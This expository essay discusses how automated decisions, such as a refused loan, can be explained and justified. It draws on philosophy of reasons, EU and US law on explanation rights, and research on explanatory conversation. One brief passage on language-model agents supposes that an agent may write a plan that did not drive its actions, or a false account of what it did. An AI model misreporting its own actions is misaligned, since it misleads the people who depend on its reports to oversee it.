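All nine studies came from the laboratory that developed the theory. A different set of categories might also reveal other patterns. For example, a model in *How people explain their own and others' behavior* (2015) has seven categories, including goals, dispositions and temporary states such as emotions. But Malle and colleagues also classified their participants' explanations in the traditional way, and the difference between personal and situational explanations averaged only 0.03.

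People usually know their own reasons better than a stranger does, and they also want to seem rational. In an experiment testing the effect of this desire, observers explaining a stranger's actions gave 1.04 reasons per action, but observers told to make the stranger look good gave 1.81, about as many as the 1.79 that people gave for their own actions. These observers knew little about the stranger, so they must have inferred or constructed the extra reasons. A lender that wants its model to look sensible has a similar motive, and even if its staff can easily think of reasons, that isn't evidence that the reasons are correct.

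### Having a reason and acting for it

Philosophers disagree about what "because" means when someone explains an action by a reason. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an action is intentional if a certain kind of "why?" question applies to it. She imagined a man pumping poisoned water into a house. Asked why he is moving his arm, he can say that he is pumping. Asked why he is pumping, he can say that he is supplying the house with water and, if asked again, that he is poisoning the people inside. Each answer places what he is doing within a larger aim. Anscombe and the philosophers who followed her thought that this makes sense of an action in a different way than identifying the event that triggered it.

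Donald Davidson replied in 1963 that this account is incomplete, because a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet not act for that reason. The finance minister who taxes sugary drinks may know both that the tax will reduce child obesity and that it will help her husband's company. Either consideration makes sense of her action. If she acted only to help the company, Davidson would say that this is because only that consideration caused her to act.

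Davidson later described a problem for his own view. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. He realises that he could let go, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His desire and belief caused him to drop the man, but he didn't do it intentionally, so they weren't his reason for doing it. A reason therefore has to cause an action in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly what that way is.

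Davidson's argument applies to explanations of models. Low savings would be a sensible reason to refuse Ana, but they played no part in the refusal. So even if we allow that models have reasons, a sensible-sounding reason doesn't explain a decision unless it contributed to that decision.

### What people expect from robots

De Graaf and Malle predicted that people would expect machines to explain themselves as people do. If they are right, Malle's theory implies that people will expect reasons for any machine behaviour that seems intentional. *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (de Graaf and Malle, 2019) reports a later experiment and concludes that people do infer mental states when they explain what a robot did.

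Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) directly compared how people interpret human and robot behaviour in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*. They showed 90 participants eight behaviours by either a person or a humanoid robot. Participants rated how intentional each behaviour was and how plausible they found seven types of explanation. The ratings were largely similar for the person and the robot, but differed somewhat on whether goals and dispositions were plausible explanations.

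In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) asked people to weigh a mental explanation of a robot's behaviour against a mechanical one. Participants leaned towards the mechanical explanations but chose a substantial number of mental ones. Perhaps people will accept "it wanted the ball" when it is the only explanation offered, but prefer an account of the robot's programming when one is available.

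People also seem to like explanations that mention a purpose. In *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025), 54 people explained what a car did in 14 driving scenarios, and 356 rated the explanations. They rated those that mentioned a purpose higher than counterfactual ones, whether a person or a computer was driving.

These findings support de Graaf and Malle's prediction about what people expect, but they don't show that robots have reasons. They may also not apply to a loan model, because Ana never sees the formula do anything. A car that brakes at a crossing, by contrast, seems to act for a purpose, and from the reason "to let the pedestrian cross" you can infer when it will probably move again.

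Explainers can also tell people what a machine responded to without implying that it has a human-like mind. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) distinguishes explanations that mention human senses from those that mention other ways of detecting things. "I heard you call" and "my microphone picked up your call" would both explain why a robot came, but the first implies a more human-like mind because it mentions a human sense.

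### Treating a model as if it had beliefs

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the best-known defence of explaining machines through beliefs and desires. You could predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance). But it is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position of the pieces, work out which moves are good, and expect it to make one of them. Dennett calls anything whose behaviour you can usefully predict this way an intentional system, whatever is inside it.

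Zerilli extends this approach to machine learning. In his example, a neural network rates prisoners' risk of reoffending from 80 inputs. Its "beliefs" are the facts it receives about a prisoner and the generalisations it learned in training. Suppose it rates people as high risk only if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 for seriousness. You can then predict that it will rate an 18-year-old whose offence scores 7 as low risk. Zerilli means that something in the network plays the role that beliefs play when we predict what a person will do, and he doesn't claim that the network literally has beliefs.

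Zerilli's main argument is that we should hold machines to the same standard as the people they replace. When a council bans tall buildings, we accept a short statement of what the councillors believed and wanted, without scans of their brains, provided that the statement fits how they behave. Zerilli thinks a short statement about a model is often enough to judge its decision, as long as it lets us predict the model's other outputs. For example, if a network identifies wolves by the snow in the background, knowing this is enough to reject its classification.

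But the explanation that snow raised the network's score for "wolf" is just as useful, and it doesn't mention beliefs. Zerilli accepts that explanations without beliefs or desires work as well if they are equally short and predictive. His argument therefore supports short, predictive explanations more strongly than it supports talk of beliefs. He also expects fuller explanations of simple systems, so by his standard the officer should show Ana the formula.

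Prediction isn't always a sufficient test of an explanation either. Zerilli considers a risk model that uses age and criminal history, both correlated with race in the data, but not race itself. An explanation that cited race might predict the scores well, but it would be unfaithful to the model. Zerilli calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it reveals a real pattern in who gets high scores.

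### Whether a model has reasons at all

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that Zerilli is mistaken on both of two views of reasons. On the first, a reason is a kind of cause that involves an attitude that something counts in favour of a decision, and it's unclear how any state of a black-box model could amount to such an attitude. On the second, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective, which requires recognisable concerns and beliefs that these models don't have. Graff recommends causal explanations and warns that talk of reasons could lead people to rely too much on a model.

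Ana's formula illustrates the objection. An officer who weighs her missed payment against her income might decide that the missed payment hardly matters, because she paid two days later, but the formula subtracts 1.0 for a missed payment every time. A "weight" in the formula is just a number that the software multiplies by. Any reasons belong to the people who designed the formula or decided to use it, and to an officer who follows its recommendation.

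*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* challenges the comparison with human decision-makers. People who give a reason often try to live up to it afterwards. If the officer tells Ana, "I refuse anyone with a missed payment," the officer will feel some pressure to treat the next applicant the same way. An explanation that separate software generates has no such effect on a black-box model. This matters more when the explanation is only an approximation, because nothing makes the model conform to it. Ana's formula will take off a point for the next missed payment anyway, so the difference matters less there.

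In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue the opposing view. They start from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well, and conclude that it can be fitting to explain the systems' outputs by the systems' own practical reasons. But working well can't be enough by itself, because a thermometer also works well and we don't explain its reading by reasons of its own.

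### Reasons a responsible person can use

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) start from what the final decision-maker needs. They imagine Herbert, a manager choosing between job applicants with the help of a hiring system. He puts April among his top three, but the system doesn't. It may be biased against her because she is a Black woman, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs.

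Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which is true, so his choice is arbitrary whether he follows the system or not. If he follows it and it is biased, he is responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her, because he couldn't have known he was doing so. Perhaps nobody else is responsible for the discrimination either, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

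Herbert and the system might disagree about the facts, such as how much experience April has, or agree on the facts but disagree about how they bear on the decision. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The bribe could be a reason against hiring April, or it could merely cancel the credit she would otherwise get for her degree. The explanation "Without the bribe, the system would have recommended her" fits both cases. Baum and colleagues therefore want explanations to state which facts counted for or against a recommendation, how strongly they counted, and which facts changed the importance of others. Herbert can then decide which of these considerations to accept as his own.

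This could help Ana's loan officer too. If the officer knows that the missed payment is a clerk's error, she can correct the file. If Ana missed the payment because she was in hospital, the officer may accept the record but think it reveals little about whether Ana will repay. The formula can't make that exception. But once the officer knows that the missed payment lowered Ana's score by one point and that Ana fell one point short, she can see that discounting it would be enough to grant the loan.

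Baum and colleagues try to avoid the question of whether the system has attitudes by using "motivating reason" loosely, for information that plays a certain role in producing the output. Their proposal can therefore withstand much of Graff's criticism, but people may still take "reason" in its ordinary sense. The phrase "consideration the system used" would help Herbert as much, with less risk of misunderstanding.

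The proposal also requires an officer with enough time and authority to overrule the model. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues against using AI to largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check its outputs. It favours roles in which people can still explain their decisions even if the AI supporting them is opaque. For example, the lender could use a model to look for errors in Ana's file and leave the judgement to the officer.

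### Three answers for Ana

If the officer had to explain the refusal in one sentence, she might say, "The model thinks you are unreliable." This sounds like a judgement of Ana's character, but the formula has no input for reliability. Someone with an income of 24 thousand, no missed payments and three years in their job would also score 3.0. Saying "the model thinks" also distances the officer from the opinion, as Malle and colleagues describe, although the lender is acting on it.

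"The lender wants to limit defaults" is a reason, and the lender is capable of having reasons. But the lender had the same aim when it granted Ben's loan, so the aim doesn't explain why Ana fell below the cut-off, only why there is one. Ana might also wrongly conclude from this explanation that somebody had considered her case and expected her to default.

"One missed payment lowered the score" is faithful to the formula, but it is the kind of explanation people give for unintentional events. Ana wouldn't learn from it that the refusal also depended on people, who chose to use this formula and set the cut-off.

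The officer could avoid most of these problems with a slightly longer answer that attributes the aim to the lender and the calculation to the formula: "We use a formula to limit our losses. It took off a point for your missed payment. Counting your income and time in your job, your score was 3.0, below our cut-off of 4.0."

### Agents that plan and pursue goals

The argument changes for language-model agents, which work towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as search engines and databases. If the lender tells such an agent to clear a backlog of applications, it might look for Ana's payslip, not find it and close her file. We could explain this by saying, "It believed the payslip was missing and wanted to clear the backlog." That helps us predict what the agent will do. If the explanation is right, the agent should process Ana's application once she sends the payslip.

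Zerilli conceded that a classifier's goals are rather trivial, since its only goal is to produce the classifications it was trained to produce. An agent can pursue one goal by different means as circumstances change, so attributing a goal to it is more informative. Malle's other categories also become useful. The agent's training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks quickly, which would be part of the causal history, and its permission to close files was an enabling factor. Graff's argument is about black-box classifiers, so it doesn't settle whether an agent like this could have reasons.

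Such explanations are relatively easy to check for some robots. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) concerns robots whose software explicitly represents beliefs, desires and intentions. If one goes to the wrong room, an engineer can look up what it had recorded about the room. A language-model agent may write out a plan, but the plan isn't necessarily what determined its actions. Zerilli could assume that classifiers were too simple to have deceptive motives, but that assumption isn't safe for an agent that can write a false account of what it did.

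Many agents learn partly by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error to get as much reward as possible. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, call "it maximized the reward" an uninformative justification. It has the same weakness as telling Ana that the lender wants to limit defaults, because it could apply to almost anything the agent does.

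Like the corrupt minister, someone can do the right thing for a bad reason. Knoks and Slavkovik's example is donating to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes. Similarly, an agent might close an incomplete file because the lender's rules require it, or because closing files is the quickest way to clear the backlog. One way to find out which reason it acted on is to rerun the case without the backlog. If the agent still closes the file, clearing the backlog probably wasn't the decisive reason.

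An agent can also defend or withdraw what it has said, which a classifier can't do. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that giving a reason means taking on commitments. Anyone who gives a reason has to repair or withdraw it if it conflicts with something else they have said. An agent may repair or withdraw its reasons within one conversation, but if it keeps no memory of that conversation, it may give the next applicant an incompatible reason.

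Even if the agent has reasons, so do the people who deploy it. If Ana asks why the lender closed her file, the answer "the agent thought your payslip was missing" may be true and useful. But a manager decided to let the agent close incomplete files without contacting the applicant first, and only the manager or a colleague can explain that decision.

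## Justifying the decision to the person it affects

Suppose the loan officer has told Ana exactly how the formula scored her, and Ana replies that it isn't fair. She is now asking for a justification of the refusal rather than an account of how it came about. Anyone can check that she scored 0.4 points lower for her three years in the job than an applicant with five years would, but checking the arithmetic doesn't establish whether a lender should hold a short time in a job against people.

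To answer it, the lender needs evidence about borrowers. It could compare repayment among people with the same income and payment record who differ only in how long they have held their jobs. This is difficult because the lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Even if people in new jobs default more often, Ana could object that the rule penalizes people whose last employer went bankrupt.

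Huang and Grote call these two parts epistemic justification, which is about whether the model is reliable, and moral justification, which is about matters such as fairness and legitimacy. Both concern the use of the model on everybody, so Huang and Grote put the burden of proof on the developers and the institution, not on the applicant. They think an unreliable model will almost inevitably lack moral justification too. But a reliable model can also lack it, for example because it predicts the wrong thing. Health costs are easy to measure, but a model that predicts them well may be a poor guide to who needs care.

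### When the stated ground is not the real one

A good justification can also be a false explanation. In Berman's benefits case, the agency told Oliver that it had refused him benefits because he could do other work. That reason might justify the refusal, but it hid the caseworker's suspicion about his neighbourhood.

This matters even if an honest caseworker would have reached the same result. Oliver might get a doctor to certify that he can't do any other job, which would defeat the stated ground. But he can't answer the suspicion, because he doesn't know about it, and the caseworker may find another ground. The same suspicion will count against his neighbours, including those who can't work. A reviewer who reads only the letters would see nothing wrong.

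Many countries require public bodies to explain their decisions. Berman says two purposes of this are to remove doubt about the true reasons and to make legal challenges easier. He also cites research showing that people are more likely to accept a decision and trust the decision-maker if they get an explanation. So an agency has a motive to explain itself whether or not the explanation is true.

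### Rules without their rationale

The designers of early expert systems had the opposite problem, because their programs gave accurate explanations that justified very little. MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics, kept a trace of its reasoning and could display the rules it had used. William Clancey tried to teach medical students with those rules and found that they didn't include the reasons behind them. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), his paper, gives the example of a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug can permanently stain growing teeth, but the rule didn't include this reason. MYCIN could show a student only that it had ruled out tetracycline because the patient was seven.

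A student who knows only the rule can't tell when to break it, but someone who knows that it exists to protect children's teeth would probably give the drug to a child who might otherwise die.

William Swartout's solution was to record the rationale while building the program. His system XPLAIN, described in 1983, started from medical facts about the heart drug digitalis and general principles of treatment, such as lowering the dose when something makes the drug more dangerous. It derived an advice program from them and saved every step of the derivation. If a doctor wanted to know why the finished program requested a patient's calcium level, XPLAIN could look up the relevant step and explain that high calcium can disturb the heart's rhythm, as digitalis can, so the two together are riskier.

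XPLAIN could do this because someone had written down the medical reasons. A model that learns from examples has no such record. If an algorithm fitted the −1.0 in Ana's formula, the only rationale for that figure is that it matches past loans. But people still decided which inputs the model could use, what it should predict and where to put the cut-off. The lender could write down its reasons for those decisions, and Ana could then challenge them.

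The tool at the Swedish public employment service gives caseworkers less explanation than MYCIN gave doctors, because its list of ten factors doesn't show how each one affected the result. According to Berman, officials described the tool as a "black box", and one complained that nobody can really tell what led to a particular result.

A caseworker in that position can't defend a good recommendation or recognise a bad one. For example, one of the listed factors is the jobseeker's city of residence. The city might matter because local jobs are scarce, which would be a sensible reason to predict a long search for work. But it might also stand in for something the agency shouldn't consider, much like Oliver's neighbourhood, and the list would look the same in both cases.

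### The refused phone contract

The leading European ruling on what a company owes someone like Ana is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025. A mobile phone company refused a woman, whom the Court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing that her credit standing was very good.

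An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this wasn't enough. The authority enforcing the ruling then decided that Dun & Bradstreet had complied, although the company had told CK nothing new. CK sued again, and the next court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the same method had produced in the six months before and after hers.

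The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025 that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The word "actually" matters because "equal weighting" may have correctly described some calculation, but apparently not the one that lost CK her contract. The Court held that if the two results differed, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached the real one. In XAI terms, the explanation has to be faithful to the calculation that produced the decision.

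The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, so the account of a random forest that goes through 100 trees one by one would fail, even though it is true. A company also can't plead that its system is too complicated to explain. The Court suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. For Ana, that could be one sentence listing the three changes that would each have got her the loan.

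It is less clear how much the company has to reveal about the role of each piece of data. In the English text of the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release from the same day, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". Under the judgment's wording alone, the Swedish tool's list of factors would almost be enough. The press release isn't binding, but its wording fits the rest of the judgment better, because naming the data used in a procedure doesn't explain the procedure.

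The Court did not require the company to show that its principles were good. The explanation is meant to let people express their view and contest the decision. A lender that lowered applicants' scores because of their star sign could satisfy this duty by explaining the rule accurately, and an applicant would then have to challenge the rule on other grounds.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would compromise such a secret, but the Court of Justice ruled that a country can't rule out access in advance like this. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests of both sides. Companies therefore can't refuse just by saying "trade secret", but the applicant may still see less than the judge does, even though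 only the applicant knows the details of her life that would show where a rule goes wrong.

### How courts have applied the ruling

Less than two weeks after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers. It warned that a general description of a scoring method would probably not be enough and that the explanation must address the person's own case.

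A German court went further that November. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports on someone who applied for a 5,000-euro loan in 2018. SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, had no record of any payment problems but gave the applicant a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". SCHUFA said that people who apply for this type of loan generally default more often. That may explain why the scoring was strict for everyone, but not why this applicant did badly. The Administrative Court of Wiesbaden held that SCHUFA must rank the factors by influence, explain how changing them would alter the score, and explain why the data it used help to predict repayment. It may keep the formula secret.

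That last duty goes beyond description and requires SCHUFA to give the epistemic part of a justification. If Ana's lender had the same duty, it would have to tell her why it thinks time in a job predicts repayment, and she could dispute that.

A later Austrian ruling may make such disputes harder. A consumer wanted the statistics that a credit bureau had linked to his age and place of residence. According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR Austrian court rules*, the Supreme Administrative Court decided in June 2026 that these general statistics aren't his personal data, even if the bureau used them to calculate his score, so he can't demand them under the general right to see one's own data. The court left open whether the bureau has to disclose them when it explains its logic. If the bureau doesn't have to, people may learn that their address counted against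 them without seeing the figures meant to justify this.

In Germany, the dispute is now about who is entitled to an explanation at all. On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice set aside the judgments in four cases in which people had demanded more information from SCHUFA. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the cases must be heard again in Dresden. For now, SCHUFA doesn't have to disclose anything more, although the court strengthened consumers' position on questions of proof, according to mobiFlip's *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026). The decisive question, according to Nicolas's *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026), is whether the company that refused the contract relied heavily on the score.

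An applicant will struggle to answer that question, because only the company knows how it decided. Companies also have a reason to play down their reliance on scores. In the Wiesbaden case, the bank argued that the score was one consideration among many, but the court found the bank's reliance on it sufficient. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a credit agency that denied making automated decisions. The court disagreed because other companies relied substantially on the agency's scores.

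Some decisions would be unlawful even if they were explained perfectly. The privacy group noyb represented a customer whom an energy supplier had automatically rejected because of an automated rating by the Austrian agency KSV1870. In September 2025, the authority prohibited KSV1870 from scoring this person for automated decisions without consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

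In April 2025, before the Wiesbaden ruling, SCHUFA announced a simpler score with twelve factors and published points, so that people could calculate their own, as PPC Land reports. The factors PwC Legal lists include the number of credit cards someone holds, the age of the oldest card and the person's own age. Someone who can calculate their score exactly may still ask why the age of their credit card should matter to a lender.

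### Two other duties to explain

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a second right to an explanation. It applies to decisions that significantly affect someone and that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. The Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, this one doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help Ana if an officer made the final choice. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

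Article 86 seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules in Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the provision defining which systems are high-risk is also in Chapter III, so a lender could argue that, until that provision applies, no system is legally high-risk and nobody can use the right. For now, Ana would be safer relying on the GDPR if she can.

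In the United States, under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. The regulation makes no exception for models that the lender doesn't understand.

The official commentary on Regulation B suggests a way to choose the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people whose total score was at or slightly above the cut-off, and reports the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. If Ben and Carla are the only such people, Ana's figures are as follows.

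| Factor | Ana's points | Average for Ben and Carla | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3.4 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Missed payments | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Years in job | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 |

Ana's letter would give her income and missed payment as the reasons and leave out her time in the job. The commentary also allows a comparison with all applicants, which could put the factors in a different order.

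These reasons have to be faithful, but they can be very brief. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. An applicant can usually work that out, since everything on the list counted against her, which isn't true of the Swedish list. The lender must also name a factor that counted even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with credit, such as the age of a car, the commentary's example. Unlike SCHUFA after the Wiesbaden ruling, an American lender doesn't have to explain in the letter why the age of a car is predictive.

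### What someone needs to contest a decision

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people have a right to explanation because they need it for "informed self-advocacy", roughly the ability to stand up for their own interests when an institution makes decisions about them. Contesting decisions is central to self-advocacy, but according to Huang and Grote, few writers have specified what an explanation must contain for a person to be able to contest a decision.

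Huang and Grote's own test is whether the information gives someone a basis for demanding that the institution revoke the decision. The information only has to show a serious enough possibility of a mistake to trigger a review. They assume that the person and the institution are adversaries, since an institution may prefer to keep its mistakes hidden. The information Ana needs depends on what went wrong.

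| What may be wrong | What Ana needs to know |
|---|---|
| Her file contains an error | What the file says about her |
| The rule doesn't fit her circumstances | Which inputs mattered, and why the lender uses them |
| The model used something it shouldn't have | Whether changing that input would have changed the result |
| The rule is bad for everyone | How reliable the model is, and why the lender chose it |

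Errors in the file are the simplest case. If a clerk recorded a missed payment by mistake, Ana will notice as soon as she is told "you would have got the loan with no missed payments". But if the lender tells her only that she needed an income of 44 thousand, she may look for a better-paid job instead of correcting the file. Whether a counterfactual exposes an error is partly luck. Huang and Grote propose that the lender show people their records and ask whether they are correct, which takes less work than any explanation and also works for black boxes.

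A rule that is sound in general can also be wrong about a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, whom a model rates as likely to suffer chronic fatigue because he is vegan. The pattern is sensible because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. To object, he has to know that his diet was decisive and why it normally matters. Similarly, Ana may have spent fifteen years at her previous firm before it closed. If the lender treats a short time in a job as a sign that someone changes jobs often, she has a good reply, but she can give it only if the lender explains why time in a job matters. This is a practical argument for the Wiesbaden court's approach.

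For someone who suspects discrimination, the most useful counterfactual usually differs from the one software would return. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a model rejects Kenji for a job. The smallest change that would have got him hired is one more year of experience, but he would also have been hired if he were white. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the second fact even though it isn't the smallest change. A single counterfactual can't be expected to give him both advice for next time and evidence of discrimination, because the advice should mention things he can change and the evidence usually concerns things he can't.

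Checking for discrimination can also require testing many counterfactuals. A non-white woman might still be rejected if she were a white woman or a non-white man, but get an interview if she were a white man. Testing each characteristic separately would miss this. With three yes-or-no characteristics, there are seven combinations of changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

Even the right counterfactual may not be enough. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and whose applications for low-skilled service jobs failed because of a personality test. It helps him to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. But he would also have to show that his disorder affected the result and that it had little or no bearing on the work.

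Huang and Grote's proposal to let people choose which changes to test would help with most of these cases, but the number of tests has to be limited, partly to protect the model. Ana, for example, knows that she scored 3.0. If the lender told her the score after each test, she could raise each of her three inputs by one in turn, get 3.1, 2.0 and 3.2, and work out all three weights from the differences. Answering only "granted" or "refused" would reveal less, but enough of these answers could still expose the rule.

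People might also waste their few tests because they don't know which of their circumstances are relevant. Vredenburgh suggests giving them caseworkers who know the law, the subject and the statistics. This seems the most realistic proposal for someone in Behm's position, and it is also the most expensive. Huang and Grote don't say what cost is acceptable.

### Whether machines face a higher standard

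The burden of such detailed explanation matters because institutions have never explained human decisions as thoroughly. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues worried that people expect too much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. They reviewed evidence that people are often opaque too, and concluded that an algorithm's decision needs the kind of justification people give each other, not an account of its inner workings.

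The Court of Justice partly agrees with them, since it accepted neither the bare algorithm nor a step-by-step account as a sufficient explanation. But it also required the company to explain what it had actually done. In principle, agencies owe Oliver the same honesty whether a caseworker or a model makes the decision. In practice, nobody can rerun a caseworker's decision with a different address to see whether the neighbourhood mattered, but rerunning a model can take seconds. So it seems reasonable to ask more of models where checking them is so easy. Caseworkers can hide their suspicions, but that is a reason to check caseworkers better rather than to accept the same concealment in explanations of models.

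Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli and colleagues in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2021) that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in some kinds of situation. Another argument for a higher standard is scale, because a bad weight in a model affects everyone the model scores, while a prejudiced loan officer harms the applicants she handles. SCHUFA handles about 320,000 enquiries a day.

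Critics of the right to explanation could use the same fact to argue for testing models centrally instead of explaining each decision. Huang and Grote describe several such views. One is that attention should shift to a model's effects on society. Another is that independent institutions should establish that models are safe, as they do for medicines, because most laypeople can't interpret an explanation correctly. These checks would probably catch a bad weight sooner than complaints from individual applicants would. But no test of the model will reveal that a clerk entered a missed payment in the wrong file. Huang and Grote's own objection is that these alternatives give individuals no role.

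The law does contain another kind of double standard. The GDPR right depends on how far a company relied on the automated score, so a lender could try to escape it by having an officer look at each score and sign the refusal. Ana would then have a weaker claim to an explanation, even if the officer always followed the formula. Regulation B avoids this problem because it applies to every refusal of credit. If an officer uses her own judgement, the reasons in the letter must relate to what she reviewed in the applicant's file.

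## Explaining in conversation

A refusal letter gives Ana one fixed explanation. On the phone, she can object, ask what a word means or change the question, and the loan officer can adapt the explanation. Researchers have studied how people manage such exchanges, and some now build software that answers questions about a model in a similar way.

### What listeners expect

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that conversation depends on a cooperative principle, by which people contribute what the conversation's purpose calls for at that point. He spelled this out in four groups of maxims, any of which the loan officer could break.

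| Maxim | What it asks of a speaker | An answer to Ana that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Say what you believe and have evidence for | "Your savings are too low." The formula doesn't use savings. |
| Quantity | Say enough, but no more than enough | "Your score was too low." Ana still doesn't know what lowered it. |
| Relevance | Keep to the point | "You missed a payment," when she asked why Carla got a loan. Carla missed one too. |
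| Manner | Be clear and avoid ambiguity | "Your time in the job affected your score." It could have been too short or too long. |

The psychologist Denis Hilton applied Grice's idea to explanations in 1990. He argued that explaining is a form of conversation, in which one person tries to fill a gap in what another knows. A true cause can therefore be a bad explanation if the listener already knows it. Ana knows she missed a payment. If she is puzzled that a single payment could matter so much, mentioning it again won't help, but it might help to say that the missed payment lowered her score by a full point and that she fell exactly one point short.

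Following the maxims can be awkward. Berman describes a man called Noah who feels sure it will rain but doesn't know where the feeling comes from. If someone asks him why he thinks so, the maxim of quality requires him to admit it's only a feeling, even if he could think of a more impressive answer.

Listeners also assume that speakers are cooperating, so they read more into an answer than it literally states. Berman imagines a bank that adds up the digits of an applicant's annual income and grants the loan if the total is even. It truthfully tells all applicants that it based its decision on their income. Ana earns 34,000, so her digits add up to 7 and the bank refuses her. She will naturally conclude that she should earn more. But the bank would also refuse her at 45,000 and give her the loan at 33,000.

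### Rules for an explanatory conversation

Douglas Walton, who with Floris Bex wrote the rules for separating argument from explanation, proposed that an examination should follow an explanation, to find out whether the explainee has understood it. The officer might ask Ana what would have happened if she had paid on time. If she answers that she would have got the loan, she has understood at least that part.

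Walton worked from theory, whereas Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, started from recorded conversations. They collected 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, Supreme Court transcripts, question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and conversations with chatbots. They labelled each piece by hand, for example as a why-question, an explanation or a counter-argument, and derived a protocol from the order in which the pieces occurred.

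Under this protocol, the explainer can answer a question or ask what it means. The explainee can then accept the explanation, ask a follow-up question or dispute what the explainer said. A dispute starts an argument within the explanation, and the two can return to explaining when it ends. So if Ana says she never missed a payment, she and the officer have to argue about her file before the officer can usefully say more about the formula.

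People did switch back and forth like this in most kinds of human conversation that Madumal and colleagues studied, though they hardly ever argued with chatbots. There was no separate examination stage. The closest thing was the explainee saying they had understood, and most kinds of dialogue usually ended with an explanation. Walton's examination stage therefore seems to be good advice more than a description of what people do.

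Madumal and colleagues tested the protocol with 14 people playing the board game Ticket to Ride on a computer. An assistant predicted where each player's opponent would build railway lines, partly from the opponent's eye movements, and explained its predictions in a chat window. The players didn't know that a person was writing the assistant's messages. When one player told the assistant that it had the opponent's destination wrong, it agreed and revised its prediction.

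Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. That figure is high partly because the person writing the assistant's messages was following the protocol, so only the players' messages could really have broken it. The researchers checked only the order of the moves, so the result doesn't show whether the players understood the predictions any better.

### Building the explanation together

Other researchers think that explainer and explainee build the explanation together, which they call co-construction, whereas a protocol can make it look as if the explainer gives a finished explanation in parts. In co-construction, even the explanandum can change during the conversation. Ana may begin by asking why the lender refused her, then want to know why a missed payment counts at all, and finally ask how to get her file corrected. The officer couldn't have prepared for all these questions before the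 call.

Co-construction relies on monitoring and scaffolding. The explainer monitors by checking whether the other person is following, and scaffolds by adjusting the help to what that person can already do. The term scaffolding comes from studies of adults helping children with a task, where the adult does only the parts that the child can't do yet and gradually helps less. The explainee takes part in both activities. When Ana asks what a cut-off is, she shows the officer what to explain next.

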